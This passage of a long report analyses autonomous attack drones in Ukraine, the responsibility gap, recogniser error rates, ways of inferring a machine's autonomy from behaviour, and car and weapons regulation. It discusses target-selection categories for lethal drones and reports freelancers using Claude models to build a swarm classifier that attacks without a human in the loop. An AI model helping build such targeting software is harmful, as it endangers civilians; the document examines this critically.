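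The computer shows that the drone could have run a recogniser, but the claim that the recogniser chose the target rests mainly on the officials' reading of the code. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. However, it is a general-purpose machine, and The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile.

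Ukrainian officials have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians, but they were already describing such drones before the deaths. InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) ("This is a bad sign") reports that on 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, described a Molniya that had attacked with only a camera and a computer on board. He expected such drones to become fully autonomous. Костенко's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (2026) reports that on 3 July he said Russia was using an autonomous version on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. The drone of 6 July was therefore probably meant to choose its own target.

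### The wrong target or the wrong path

People chose the gas station, and software kept the drone on course by comparing the view below with stored images. The recogniser was supposed to pick an object at the station, and the drone also needed a way to steer past obstacles. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the station. That is a navigation failure, and it isn't evidence that the recogniser mistook a person or a wall for a propane tank.

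The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. If the recogniser mistook part of the building for a tank, the drone hit the wall because it chose the wrong target. If the recogniser correctly identified a tank behind the building and the drone flew straight at it, the error was in the path. An investigator could distinguish the two by working out where the drone would have gone without the wall. That requires a recording of the camera's video and the recogniser's output, and nobody has published one.

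Each failure also needs a different remedy. Engineers could reduce wrong choices of target with better training images, but they would need better obstacle avoidance to reduce collisions with buildings.

Neither remedy would have made this attack safe for civilians. If everything had worked, the drone would have exploded at a propane tank in a gas station in mid-afternoon and might well have killed more people. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia was testing its autonomous drones on pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, as well as on military recruitment centres. People chose the station before launch, and that decision put civilians in the most danger.

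### Ten drones near Bakhmut

A report of an earlier Ukrainian test appeared on 10 June 2026, a month before the strike. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays what Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer, told New Scientist at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that in 2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters, set to "Terminator mode", to the front near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones were to search an area and attack what they found there. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. The drones had no link to a pilot and sent back no video.

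The whole account depends on Kokhanovskyy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, because it officially denies fielding such systems. Kokhanovskyy may be telling the truth, but he has an interest in promoting the technology, since he builds drones and, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), wants Ukraine to relax its rule against fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack.

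Even he did not see the killings. Drones with human pilots surveyed the area afterwards, and the reported losses were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The sector was heavily contested, so artillery or other drones could have caused some of that damage. If the count is right and one drone was enough for each target, about seven of the ten are unaccounted for. They may have struck the same targets, crashed or found nothing. Without video, the test can't show which happened, so it is very weak evidence of how reliably the recognisers worked.

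Writers have nevertheless treated the deaths as established. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) states that the swarm killed at least two combatants. There may also have been other tests like this one, which was described as a one-off. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine was using Russian-occupied Crimea to test systems that choose their own targets. Meduza reports no deaths from those attacks.

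Before the Zaporizhzhia strike, people reportedly specified one gas station and certain objects that might be in it. If Kokhanovskyy is right, they decided less before the test near Bakhmut, choosing an area and letting the drones attack whatever was there.

### Choosing a category instead of a target

With last-mile guidance, a pilot sees a particular truck and decides to attack it. When a drone chooses its own targets, someone approves a category before launch, such as trucks in a certain area, and the recogniser identifies which objects belong to it. The person giving approval does not yet know who will be near the target, and the truck may not have arrived.

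A category also leaves out most of what a pilot might consider. A system that recognises trucks will identify one carrying wounded soldiers as a target unless its designers have trained it to tell the difference. A system that recognises propane tanks can't determine whether a tank supplies an army or a row of houses. By law, an attacker must judge whether an object is a military target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. These judgements depend on facts that may not be visible from the air.

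Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Russia-based freelancers used the AI company's Claude models to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The freelancers trained a classifier on footage of fighting in Ukraine and divided its targets, which included a "person" class, into "enemy" and "friendly". They designed the system to attack without a human in the loop. Anthropic, which banned the accounts, mentions no class for civilians or surrendering soldiers. The report describes tests in simulation and on electronic hardware but no use in combat, so it is evidence of what the developers wanted rather than how such drones behave.

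The harm a category does also depends on where people apply it. A hypothetical recogniser correctly identifies 90 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for military trucks. The table shows what happens when an army uses it in two places.

| | Military trucks | Civilian vehicles | Correct identifications | Mistaken identifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly deserted front line | 10 | 2 | 9 | 0.1 |
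| Town behind the front | 10 | 400 | 9 | 20 |

About 1 per cent of the vehicles the recogniser labels as military on the front line are civilian, compared with 69 per cent in the town. A commander who picks the area therefore has more influence over civilian deaths than an engineer who improves the recogniser slightly. Even if the error rate in the town fell from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, almost half of the vehicles labelled as military would still be civilian. The Patriot batteries of 2003 had the same problem, with few missiles among many friendly aircraft.

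### What training images can't settle

A recogniser, like a learned driver, can do worse in use than in tests because of distribution shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They copied the original procedure as closely as they could, but existing networks were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the original. A drop from 90 to 78 per cent would more than double the number of mistakes.

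Larger changes to the images reduced accuracy more. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet* (2019), a collection of photographs of household objects taken from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Networks that did well on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these photographs. A drone can seldom control its viewing angle or the background, and it may encounter smoke, snow or a burnt-out vehicle.

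These results are old, and training on more varied images has since greatly reduced the problem. In 2021, OpenAI presented CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. It scored 76 per cent on ImageNet and 72 per cent on ObjectNet, while an older network with the same ImageNet score reached only 33 per cent on ObjectNet. How well a recogniser copes with a change of scene depends heavily on the variety of its training images.

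That variety is a reason for concern about the Molniya. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that its developers had trained it "in virtual reality to track specific objects". Virtual scenes, like the simulators used to train cars and fighter aircraft, include only the differences that somebody thought to simulate.

In war, unlike in household photographs, the enemy changes the scene on purpose. Soldiers hide vehicles under nets, put up dummies and capture equipment from one another. Both armies also use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a network trained on pictures to recognise enemy vehicles may have learned to recognise markings or backgrounds instead. Testers can measure its failure rate only on camouflage that already exists.

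A recogniser normally gives each object a score, and the designers decide how high the score must be before the drone attacks. Raising this threshold is a simple way to reduce mistaken attacks, but the drone will also miss more targets. It does not help when the recogniser gives a high score to the wrong object, which can happen even when the object is unlike anything in its training data.

### The responsibility gap

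If a drone kills someone whom nobody chose as a target, it may be unclear who is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. Normally, a manufacturer answers for defects and an operator for misuse. But Matthias argued that neither can predict what a machine will do if it changes its own rules as it operates, so blaming either would be unfair. On his view, a society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

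Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and they no longer control a machine that learns and decides for itself. The commander ordered the mission but not the attack on those soldiers. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow believed a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

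The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for what their weapons do. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that even if nobody controls a particular attack, somebody decided to use the weapon in those circumstances. On this view, a drone's unpredictability doesn't excuse the commander who chose to launch it. An officer who doesn't know how a drone will behave in a crowded town has a good reason not to send it there.

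Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that this is enough. International criminal law generally requires intent, and a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a drone that is out of contact kills in a way the commander could not foresee. He asks, for example, who intended the deaths in the Zaporizhzhia strike, since the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim".

The strike is a poor example of the gap. Whoever sent the drone chose a working gas station in a city. They could expect that an explosion there could kill people, even without knowing which tank the drone would pick or that it would hit a wall on the way. If a pilot had flown the same drone into the same wall, hardly anyone would say that nobody was responsible. A gunner who shells a gas station and hits the house next door is still to blame. The commanders are responsible here because they chose the target, and using a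 recogniser doesn't reduce that responsibility.

Matthias's argument also fits this drone poorly because he was writing about machines that go on learning in use, while Kushnikov calls the Molniya a "preprogrammed tool". If its model no longer changed once deployed, as his description suggests, its developers could have tested it before the attack as often as they liked. They also knew what they had trained it to find. Nvidia's position is different because it sells the computer to students and start-ups for many purposes and does not sell it in Russia.

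The problem is harder if an army sends the same drone to a military fuel depot at night, after careful testing, and it attacks a heating tank at a school that looks much like the tanks in the depot. Nobody intended to attack a school, and the tests had not revealed the risk. The commander may still be at fault if the school was close to the depot. But if it was several kilometres away, it is hard to identify anything the commander should have done differently. This is the case that Matthias and Sparrow had in mind, and the commander's general responsibility for the weapon does not determine how much blame the commander deserves.

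The Ukrainian test is easier to judge, even though its drones had more freedom. If commanders really sent them to kill everything in an area, they accepted the death of anyone who was there. If a civilian had died, the commanders could not have excused themselves by saying that the recognition software made a surprising choice. The responsibility gap is widest when people rely on software to make fine distinctions, such as between two kinds of tank, and have good reason to trust it.

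In practice, investigators may instead struggle to find out who launched the drone and what it did. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. But the Zaporizhzhia drone's computer was not encrypted, and if officials read it correctly, it contained a written record of the intended kinds of target, which investigators seldom get from a human pilot. It did not reveal who gave the order, and encryption could easily hide such a record in future drones.

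### Could a weapon that sees spare civilians?

Some experts argue that armies should be required to put AI into weapons. As Kramer summarises their case, a drone with a recogniser can examine a target before striking, though imperfectly, whereas an artillery shell or unguided bomb hits whatever is below. Suppose a shell lands within 100 metres of its aiming point and a drone within five. The shell could land anywhere in an area 400 times as large. If the target is a lone military vehicle near a block of flats, the residents are much safer with the drone.

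However, a drone's ability to see its target protects people only if whoever uses the drone wants to spare them. The Kyiv Independent's *At least 7 killed, 61 injured in Russian attacks across Ukraine* quotes the regional governor's claim that a Russian pilot deliberately "hunted" a taxi driver near Zaporizhzhia with a camera-equipped drone. Gwara Media (2026) reports that on 2 July, four days before the autonomous strike, a drone on a fibre-optic cable hit a gas station in Kharkiv and injured three people, including a seven-year-old. Both pilots could see their targets through cameras. The Molniya's recogniser also helped it find a civilian object more precisely.

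To spare civilians, designers would have to train a drone not to attack in some situations, for example when it detects people who are not fighting. That would be more valuable than accuracy alone, and software can follow such a rule without anger or fatigue. But the rule would depend on the same kind of recognition that fails in unfamiliar scenes. The camera would also miss anyone under a roof, and according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the people near the Zaporizhzhia explosion were sheltering.

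The comparison with a shell also holds only if the number of attacks stays the same. Autonomous drones need no trained pilots, and Russia launched them at Zaporizhzhia in waves. If they killed half as many civilians per attack but led to three times as many attacks, civilian deaths would rise by 50 per cent. There are no public figures for civilian deaths per strike with and without autonomous targeting, so the claim that weapons with sight are safer is plausible but untested in this war.

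### Answers to the four questions

In Zaporizhzhia, people reportedly programmed a gas station as the destination and trained a recogniser on the kinds of object to attack. They could foresee an explosion at a place full of civilians, but not which object the drone would pick or that it would hit a wall first. Near Bakhmut, according to one manufacturer, people chose an area and left all decisions within it to the drones. Nobody could intervene after launch in either case, because the drones had no link to a person. No public record shows how Russia changed its drones after the Zaporizhzhia strike, or whether it saw the deaths as a failure. Ukraine has officially kept its rule against fully autonomous targeting in the final stage, and Kokhanovskyy's next system, a battery of 64 interceptor drones, still needs a person for the last step.

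## Measuring a machine's independence from its observed behaviour

Ukrainian officials used the Zaporizhzhia drone's wreckage, its computer and the absence of radio signals to judge how independent it was. Most outsiders have much less evidence. A police officer following a car, or an air-defence crew watching a drone approach, may see only how the machine moves. If the drone's movements revealed how independent it was, the crew would know whether jamming was likely to work. Pittman proposed a way to estimate a machine's level of autonomy from its observed actions. He thinks outsiders need such a method because a system may be more or less autonomous in use than its designers stated.

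### Scales written for designers

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea robots, published a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it carries out the action unless the person stops it in time. At levels 7, 8 and 9, it does the whole job, and the levels differ only in when it reports to the person: always, on request, or when its program determines that a report is needed. A diver who sees a robot arm close a valve can't tell which of these five levels applies, because they differ only in the communication between the computer and its operator.

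A later framework, ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), rates a system's independence from people together with the difficulty of its mission and environment, so an assessor has to know the mission. A drone circling a field may be following a fixed path or searching for a particular person, and these tasks differ greatly in difficulty even if the circles look the same. Pittman found that people apply such scales during design or testing, when they know the system's goals and can inspect its internal states.

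### Counting interventions

Another approach is to count how often people step in. Meakin's *Quantifying Turing* (2021) extends the model behind ALFUS into a method for comparing any two systems that do similar work, including people. As Pittman summarises it, the measure of independence rests on the ratio

(changes in the environment − supervisor interactions) / changes in the environment.

If a car deals with 1,000 changes around it and its supervisor interacts with it 20 times, the ratio is 980/1,000, or 0.98.

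The ratio depends on what the assessor counts as a change. If the assessor divides the same drive into 10,000 smaller changes, the 20 interactions give a ratio of 0.998. The ratio also rises when a supervisor fails to act, so in Tempe the seconds when Uber's operator was not watching the road would have counted in favour of the car's independence.

Meakin distinguishes a machine's independence during a mission from its independence in preparing for it. Learned systems can score very differently on the two. For example, a frozen network may drive for hours without help even though engineers spent months choosing its training data.

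Researchers have proposed similar measures for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) suggests recording how much involvement an agent requests to complete a task successfully. Counting only successful runs deals with part of the Tempe problem, since an agent that fails without asking for help gets no credit for independence. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) combines how often an agent takes initiative and how much control it has over decisions into a score, and recommends tracking that score while the agent is in use because it can drift from the range that developers set. Both methods need a log of the exchanges between agent and user, which a bystander doesn't have.

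### California's disengagement reports

For years, California published the best-known intervention counts. Companies testing autonomous cars there had to report every disengagement, meaning each time the technology failed or someone had to switch off the autonomous mode for safety. The last annual reports cover more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles warned in its announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

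Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that the robotaxi developer Nuro averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. Nuro's software may have got worse, or the company may have moved its tests to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner. The average doesn't show which explanation is correct. A company could also improve its figure by making its test drivers more reluctant to intervene, which would make the tests more dangerous.

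The reports also left out cars operating under deployment permits, so they missed most of Waymo's commercial driving. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' association, questioned whether disengagements were valid evidence of safety. The association had an interest in reporting less, but the DMV came to a similar view in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, accepting the argument that companies had to report too many routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

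California stopped requiring companies to report disengagements on 28 April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must now report system failures, mileage, cars stranded in traffic lanes and, during testing, hard braking. A bystander with a camera could count some of these events. The new measures are probably more useful than disengagements for judging safety, but they are less closely related to independence, because cars driven by humans also brake hard and break down.

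### Pittman's edit distance

Pittman's measure compares what the machine does with what people do. It requires neither a log nor any knowledge of the machine's goals.

1. Researchers build a table of human actions for a particular kind of machine. A left turn by a car, for example, has a speed, a duration and an angle.
2. An observer watches the machine and looks up each of its actions in the table. The algorithm keeps an action if it is there and ignores it otherwise.
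3. When the observation ends, the algorithm checks whether the observed actions and the human actions form the same set. If they don't, it calculates nothing.
4. If they do, it calculates the edit distance between the two sequences, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other.
5. The distance gives a level on the SAE scale for cars. A score below 2 means level 1, a score from 2.0 to 2.9 means level 2, and so on up to 5.9 for level 5.

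The underlying assumption is that a machine is more autonomous the less its actions resemble a person's.

Suppose that a human driver and a car approach the same junction.

| Order | Human driver | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signals | Slows |
| 2 | Slows | Signals |
| 3 | Stops | Stops |
| 4 | Turns | Turns |

Both sequences contain the same four actions, so the algorithm continues. Plain edit distance allows inserting, deleting or replacing an action. Replacing the first two makes the sequences match, so the distance is 2 and the car is at level 2. Another common version, used in earlier work that Pittman built on, counts swapping two neighbouring actions as a single edit. With that version, the distance is 1 and the same car is at level 1.

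The score also grows with the length of the observation. If the car makes the same swap at ten junctions, the plain distance is 20, far above the top of the scale. Dividing by the number of actions would prevent this, but sequences of equal length could then never score above 1, and every car would be at level 1 unless the thresholds also changed.

### Why a perfect imitator scores zero

A more basic problem with learned systems is that this measure can put two cars at the same level when only one has a human supervisor. Suppose the same network, trained to copy human drivers, controls both cars. The first has an attentive supervisor, and the second has no steering wheel and nobody inside. If both drive exactly as the table predicts, both have a distance of 0 and are at level 1, at which a person does most of the driving. The second car should be at level 4 or above.

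The measure depends on how engineers trained the car, not on how much help it gets. Self-play policies would tend to score higher because they develop their own habits. Adding half an hour of recorded human driving, as Cornelisse and her colleagues did, would probably lower the score, although the cars would need no more supervision than before.

The measure also leaves out the behaviour that looks least like a human's. A table of pilots' left turns would probably not include the X-62A agent's method of banking right and pushing, so the algorithm would discard that action. A car that never signalled would get no score, because its set of actions would differ from the human set.

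Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical framework and says the algorithm isn't meant as a guide to implementing it. He acknowledges that the measure works only for actions with a recorded human equivalent, and that biased or deliberately misleading observations could distort it. He claims only that the score gives a minimum level of independence, since observation can't establish a maximum.

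That last qualification answers the objection about the imitator, because "at least level 1" is true of the car without a steering wheel, but such a rating doesn't help anyone who has to deal with that car. It also doesn't prevent the opposite error of overestimating automation. If a learner driver with no automation slows down before signalling, plain edit distance puts her at level 2 or above, when the correct answer is level 0. The scale has no score for level 0, so even a driver who matches the table perfectly counts as partly automated.

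### Telling machine drivers from human ones

Other researchers have tried the easier task of telling whether a person or a machine is driving. In *Are you a robot?*, Maresca, Grazioli and colleagues (2024) recorded licensed drivers and an autonomous driving program in the same simulated scenes. Their classifiers identified the driver correctly about 80 per cent of the time from video, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and about 93 per cent when they also received data such as speed, acceleration and lane position.

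Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SVBRD-LLM*, filmed Waymo's cars among ordinary traffic at a junction in Austin. A language model compared the paths of the Waymo cars with those of the other cars and proposed rules for telling them apart, and the researchers kept the 20 that held up in testing. The Waymo cars left a gap of 3.1 seconds to the car ahead, compared with 1.8 seconds for human drivers, and accelerated more smoothly. The best single rule, that Waymo cars don't rush through yellow or red lights, was right 79 per cent of the time. Most of the useful clues concerned how a car performed an action, such as how smoothly it braked, whereas Pittman's algorithm compares only which actions occur and in what order.

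Together, the rules identified 90 per cent of vehicles correctly, including 98 per cent of the Waymo cars. Combined with the published F1-score, another measure of accuracy, these figures imply that about 70 per cent of the test vehicles were Waymo cars and that the method mistook about 30 per cent of human-driven cars for Waymo cars. If only 10 of the next 1,000 cars at a junction were Waymo's, the method would flag nearly all of them, along with about 290 cars driven by people.

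People have found the task hard too. In *Towards human-compatible autonomous car*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022) seated 69 passengers behind a thick black drape that hid the front seats and took them around a road circuit in Guangzhou. The passengers recognised the AI driver more often than chance would predict, but when a person was driving, they did about as well as guessing. The difference between AI and human driving may be shrinking. *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a simulator test in which people met a car turning left at a junction and judged who was controlling it. The paper describes its model's behaviour as "already quite close" to that of human drivers.

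Even a perfect detector of self-driving cars would not show how independent a car is. It could identify a Waymo car in Austin, but not whether the car decided to pass a school bus by itself or after an answer from an agent in Michigan. Detectors will also become less accurate if manufacturers make their cars drive more like people, even though the cars will be just as independent as before.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

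Goal-directedness is a different property from independence, but researchers can measure it more precisely. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and walks towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

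(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the cheese's position predicts the mouse's movements equally well.

The researchers tested the measure in a small grid world with a cliff. As they made a policy's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. The score of an optimal policy also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. For the same reason, a car that stays in its lane on a straight, empty road gives little evidence of its goals.

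MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the score from observation alone, because the calculation requires running other policies in the same environment. The score also depends on which goals the observer thinks to test. The mouse that learned to run to the corner of its maze would score just as well for seeking cheese, as long as the cheese stayed in that corner. A high score doesn't show who is in control either, since a remotely piloted drone can head for its target as purposefully as an autonomous one.

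Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a language model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They asked the model to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. An observer who saw only those moves might conclude that the model had been told to collect keys.

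The researchers then trained small networks to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Such evidence can help distinguish a model that is heading for the wrong goal from one that has misjudged where the right goal is, but collecting it requires access to the model's internals.

Rajcic and Søgaard go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states. Arghal and colleagues list vague goals, uncertainty and the presence of other agents among the pair's objections to behavioural methods. City traffic involves all three, whereas the mouse example avoids them by starting with one mouse and a known piece of cheese. Its success is therefore little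 evidence that the method would work on a street.

### Cutting off the human input

Outsiders can learn more about a machine if they interfere with it as well as watch it. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared small artificial agents that had evolved different internal wiring to solve the same navigation task. A measure based only on inputs and outputs must give the same value to two agents that behave identically. Measures that involve putting the agents into states they might never reach by themselves can detect differences in the wiring.

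The most direct intervention on a car or a drone is to cut its link to people and see what changes. Jamming does this to a drone that relies on radio. But if the jammed drone keeps following a moving truck, the test can't establish whether a person chose the truck and last-mile guidance took over, or the drone chose the truck itself.

A short test can also miss a machine's dependence on people if the machine rarely needs their help. A Waymo car with its link to remote staff cut might drive normally for hours, until it reached an unlit traffic light and could not get the help it requested.

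## Rules for systems that learn: vehicle approval, the Pentagon directive and the Geneva talks

Regulators can demand test results, inspect the developer's records and refuse to let a machine operate, whereas a bystander has to infer its independence from how it moves. Rules for cars and weapons have developed separately, but learned software raises the same three questions for both: what a developer must show before the system is used, whether the developer must test it again after retraining, and whether it may keep learning after deployment.

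American policies on autonomous cars and weapons started from opposite views of the human role, but in practice they were similar in that neither required a person to approve each action. Firlej and Taeihagh compared the policies as they stood in 2018. Since 2012, the Pentagon had required that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise judgement over the use of force. The Department of Transportation had just published guidance, known as AV 3.0, that no longer assumed a car needed human control, although many states still did. Both policies relied heavily on confidence in the system's performance, which makes the requirements for establishing that confidence important.

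### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

In the United States, no federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate later and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, so a car could meet all of them and still drive badly.

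Most of Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval instead. Under a 1958 UN agreement, a manufacturer submits an example of a vehicle or component, a national authority checks it against detailed rules, and other countries that apply the same rules accept the result. Every vehicle the manufacturer then builds must match the approved type. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation for self-driving cars. The government planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

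| | United States | EU and UN type approval | Britain's 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manufacturer certifies the vehicle; some states also require permits | Authority examines the vehicle and the manufacturer's safety processes | Government decides whether the car can drive itself safely and legally |
| New software | Manufacturer decides when to release it | Manufacturer needs further approval if the update affects approved characteristics | Car has to keep meeting the conditions of its authorisation |
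| In service | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | Manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports safety problems | Government monitors performance and can suspend an authorisation |

Type approval needs a standard for good driving. The UN's Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves, uses a "competent and careful human driver" as the benchmark, and the British Act uses nearly the same phrase, "careful and competent". Guidance attached to the UN regulation turns the phrase into numbers for a few situations, such as when the car ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary one. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, then another 0.6 seconds to reach a braking force of 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, such a driver needs about 42 metres to stop. If the stationary car appears at 50 metres, the automated car should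 avoid it, but if it appears at 30 metres, a crash would not show that the system drives worse than a competent and careful driver.

These numbers apply equally well to written rules and learned policies because they specify only what the car has to achieve. But they cover only situations that somebody has modelled, and nobody has published reaction times for, say, a cyclist carrying a ladder past roadworks.

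Regulators have therefore moved towards broader evidence for fully automated cars. A 2022 EU regulation requires tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and reports from vehicles in service. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a similar draft global regulation and sent it to its parent forum for a vote in June. The draft's central document is a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. This suits learned software better than a fixed list of tests, because a developer could train the software to pass those tests. However, the authority then has to judge an argument written by the company that wants the approval.

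### When an update is a different driver

UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have an audited process for managing software updates and to record whether each update affects anything an authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer has to get the approval extended before releasing the update. Software relevant to an approval can carry an identification number, so an inspector can check which version a car has.

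When software consists of written rules, an engineer can often tell what an update will affect by looking at what changed. New code for the radio, for example, shouldn't affect the brakes. But retraining a driving network to handle roundabouts may also change how it behaves at pedestrian crossings, and engineers can find this out only by testing.

An average score can hide such changes. Suppose the old version failed in 20 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one fails in 10. The new version may have fixed 18 of the old failures and added eight of its own. A regulator who considers only whether the car is safer overall will approve it, but one who also checks whether it has become worse at anything will want to examine those eight scenes, particularly if they all involve children.

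It is impractical to prove every new version safe on the road from scratch. To be 95 per cent confident that a version crashes less than once in 829,000 km, the human average mentioned earlier, a developer would need about 2.5 million km without a crash. Fifty test cars that each drive 300 km a day would take five and a half months. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in less than a week, but only once the public is using the new version. Regulators therefore accept simulation before release and monitoring afterwards.

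American rules allow much faster updates than type approval does. They let Waymo send its school-bus fix to every car within two weeks, but they had also let it release the version that caused the problem without outside approval. Under type approval, an authority would have had a chance to object to both releases. Whether that check is worth the delay depends on how often an authority would notice a fault that the company's own engineers had missed, and there is little evidence on this.

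Type approval also allows little learning after deployment, because a car that adjusted its own parameters would soon differ from the approved example. American self-certification does not have this obstacle, although a manufacturer would still be responsible for any defect its car developed through learning.

ISO/PAS 8800, a technical standard for AI in road vehicles, fills some of the gaps between these laws. The International Organization for Standardization published it in December 2024. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for each learned component, justify the data they trained it on, and keep checking their assumptions once the vehicles are in use. The standard is voluntary and has no pass mark, so auditors can use it to decide what evidence to request, but not how much is enough. The EU's AI Act adds little, because it leaves vehicles largely to their own approval rules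 and excludes military systems.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It binds the Pentagon and the armed forces but is not a law. The current public version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

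By these definitions, the last-mile guidance used in Ukraine is semi-autonomous, because the pilot has picked out one truck. A drone that attacks any propane tank it recognises is autonomous. But the word "intended" leaves some room for interpretation. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The difference may then be an instruction to the crew, which a commander under pressure can change faster than an engineer can change the software. The directive forbids commanders to make that change without approval.

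Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must verify that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or prompt an operator for more input. Before fielding, they need results from tests in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon.

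The word "appropriate" has no numerical definition, unlike the model driver's reaction time. Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the United States avoided the word "control" because it might imply that a weapon needs constant human input. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing where, when and against what to use a weapon that then acts alone. The policy therefore permits a great deal. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, said when the 2023 version came out that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

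Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior review, as long as they target objects rather than people. They must still meet the testing requirements. A Patriot battery defending a base against ballistic missiles would probably qualify for the exemption, even in automatic mode, which was in use when a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003. The exemption makes sense for attacks that leave no time for human decisions, but it depends on human supervision, which Hawley considered unreliable in the Patriot system.

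### Testing a retrained weapon

The directive requires officials to review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those covered by the earlier approval. Smaller changes don't need a new review, but any change made after the weapon's initial operational tests must go through appropriate testing "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded".

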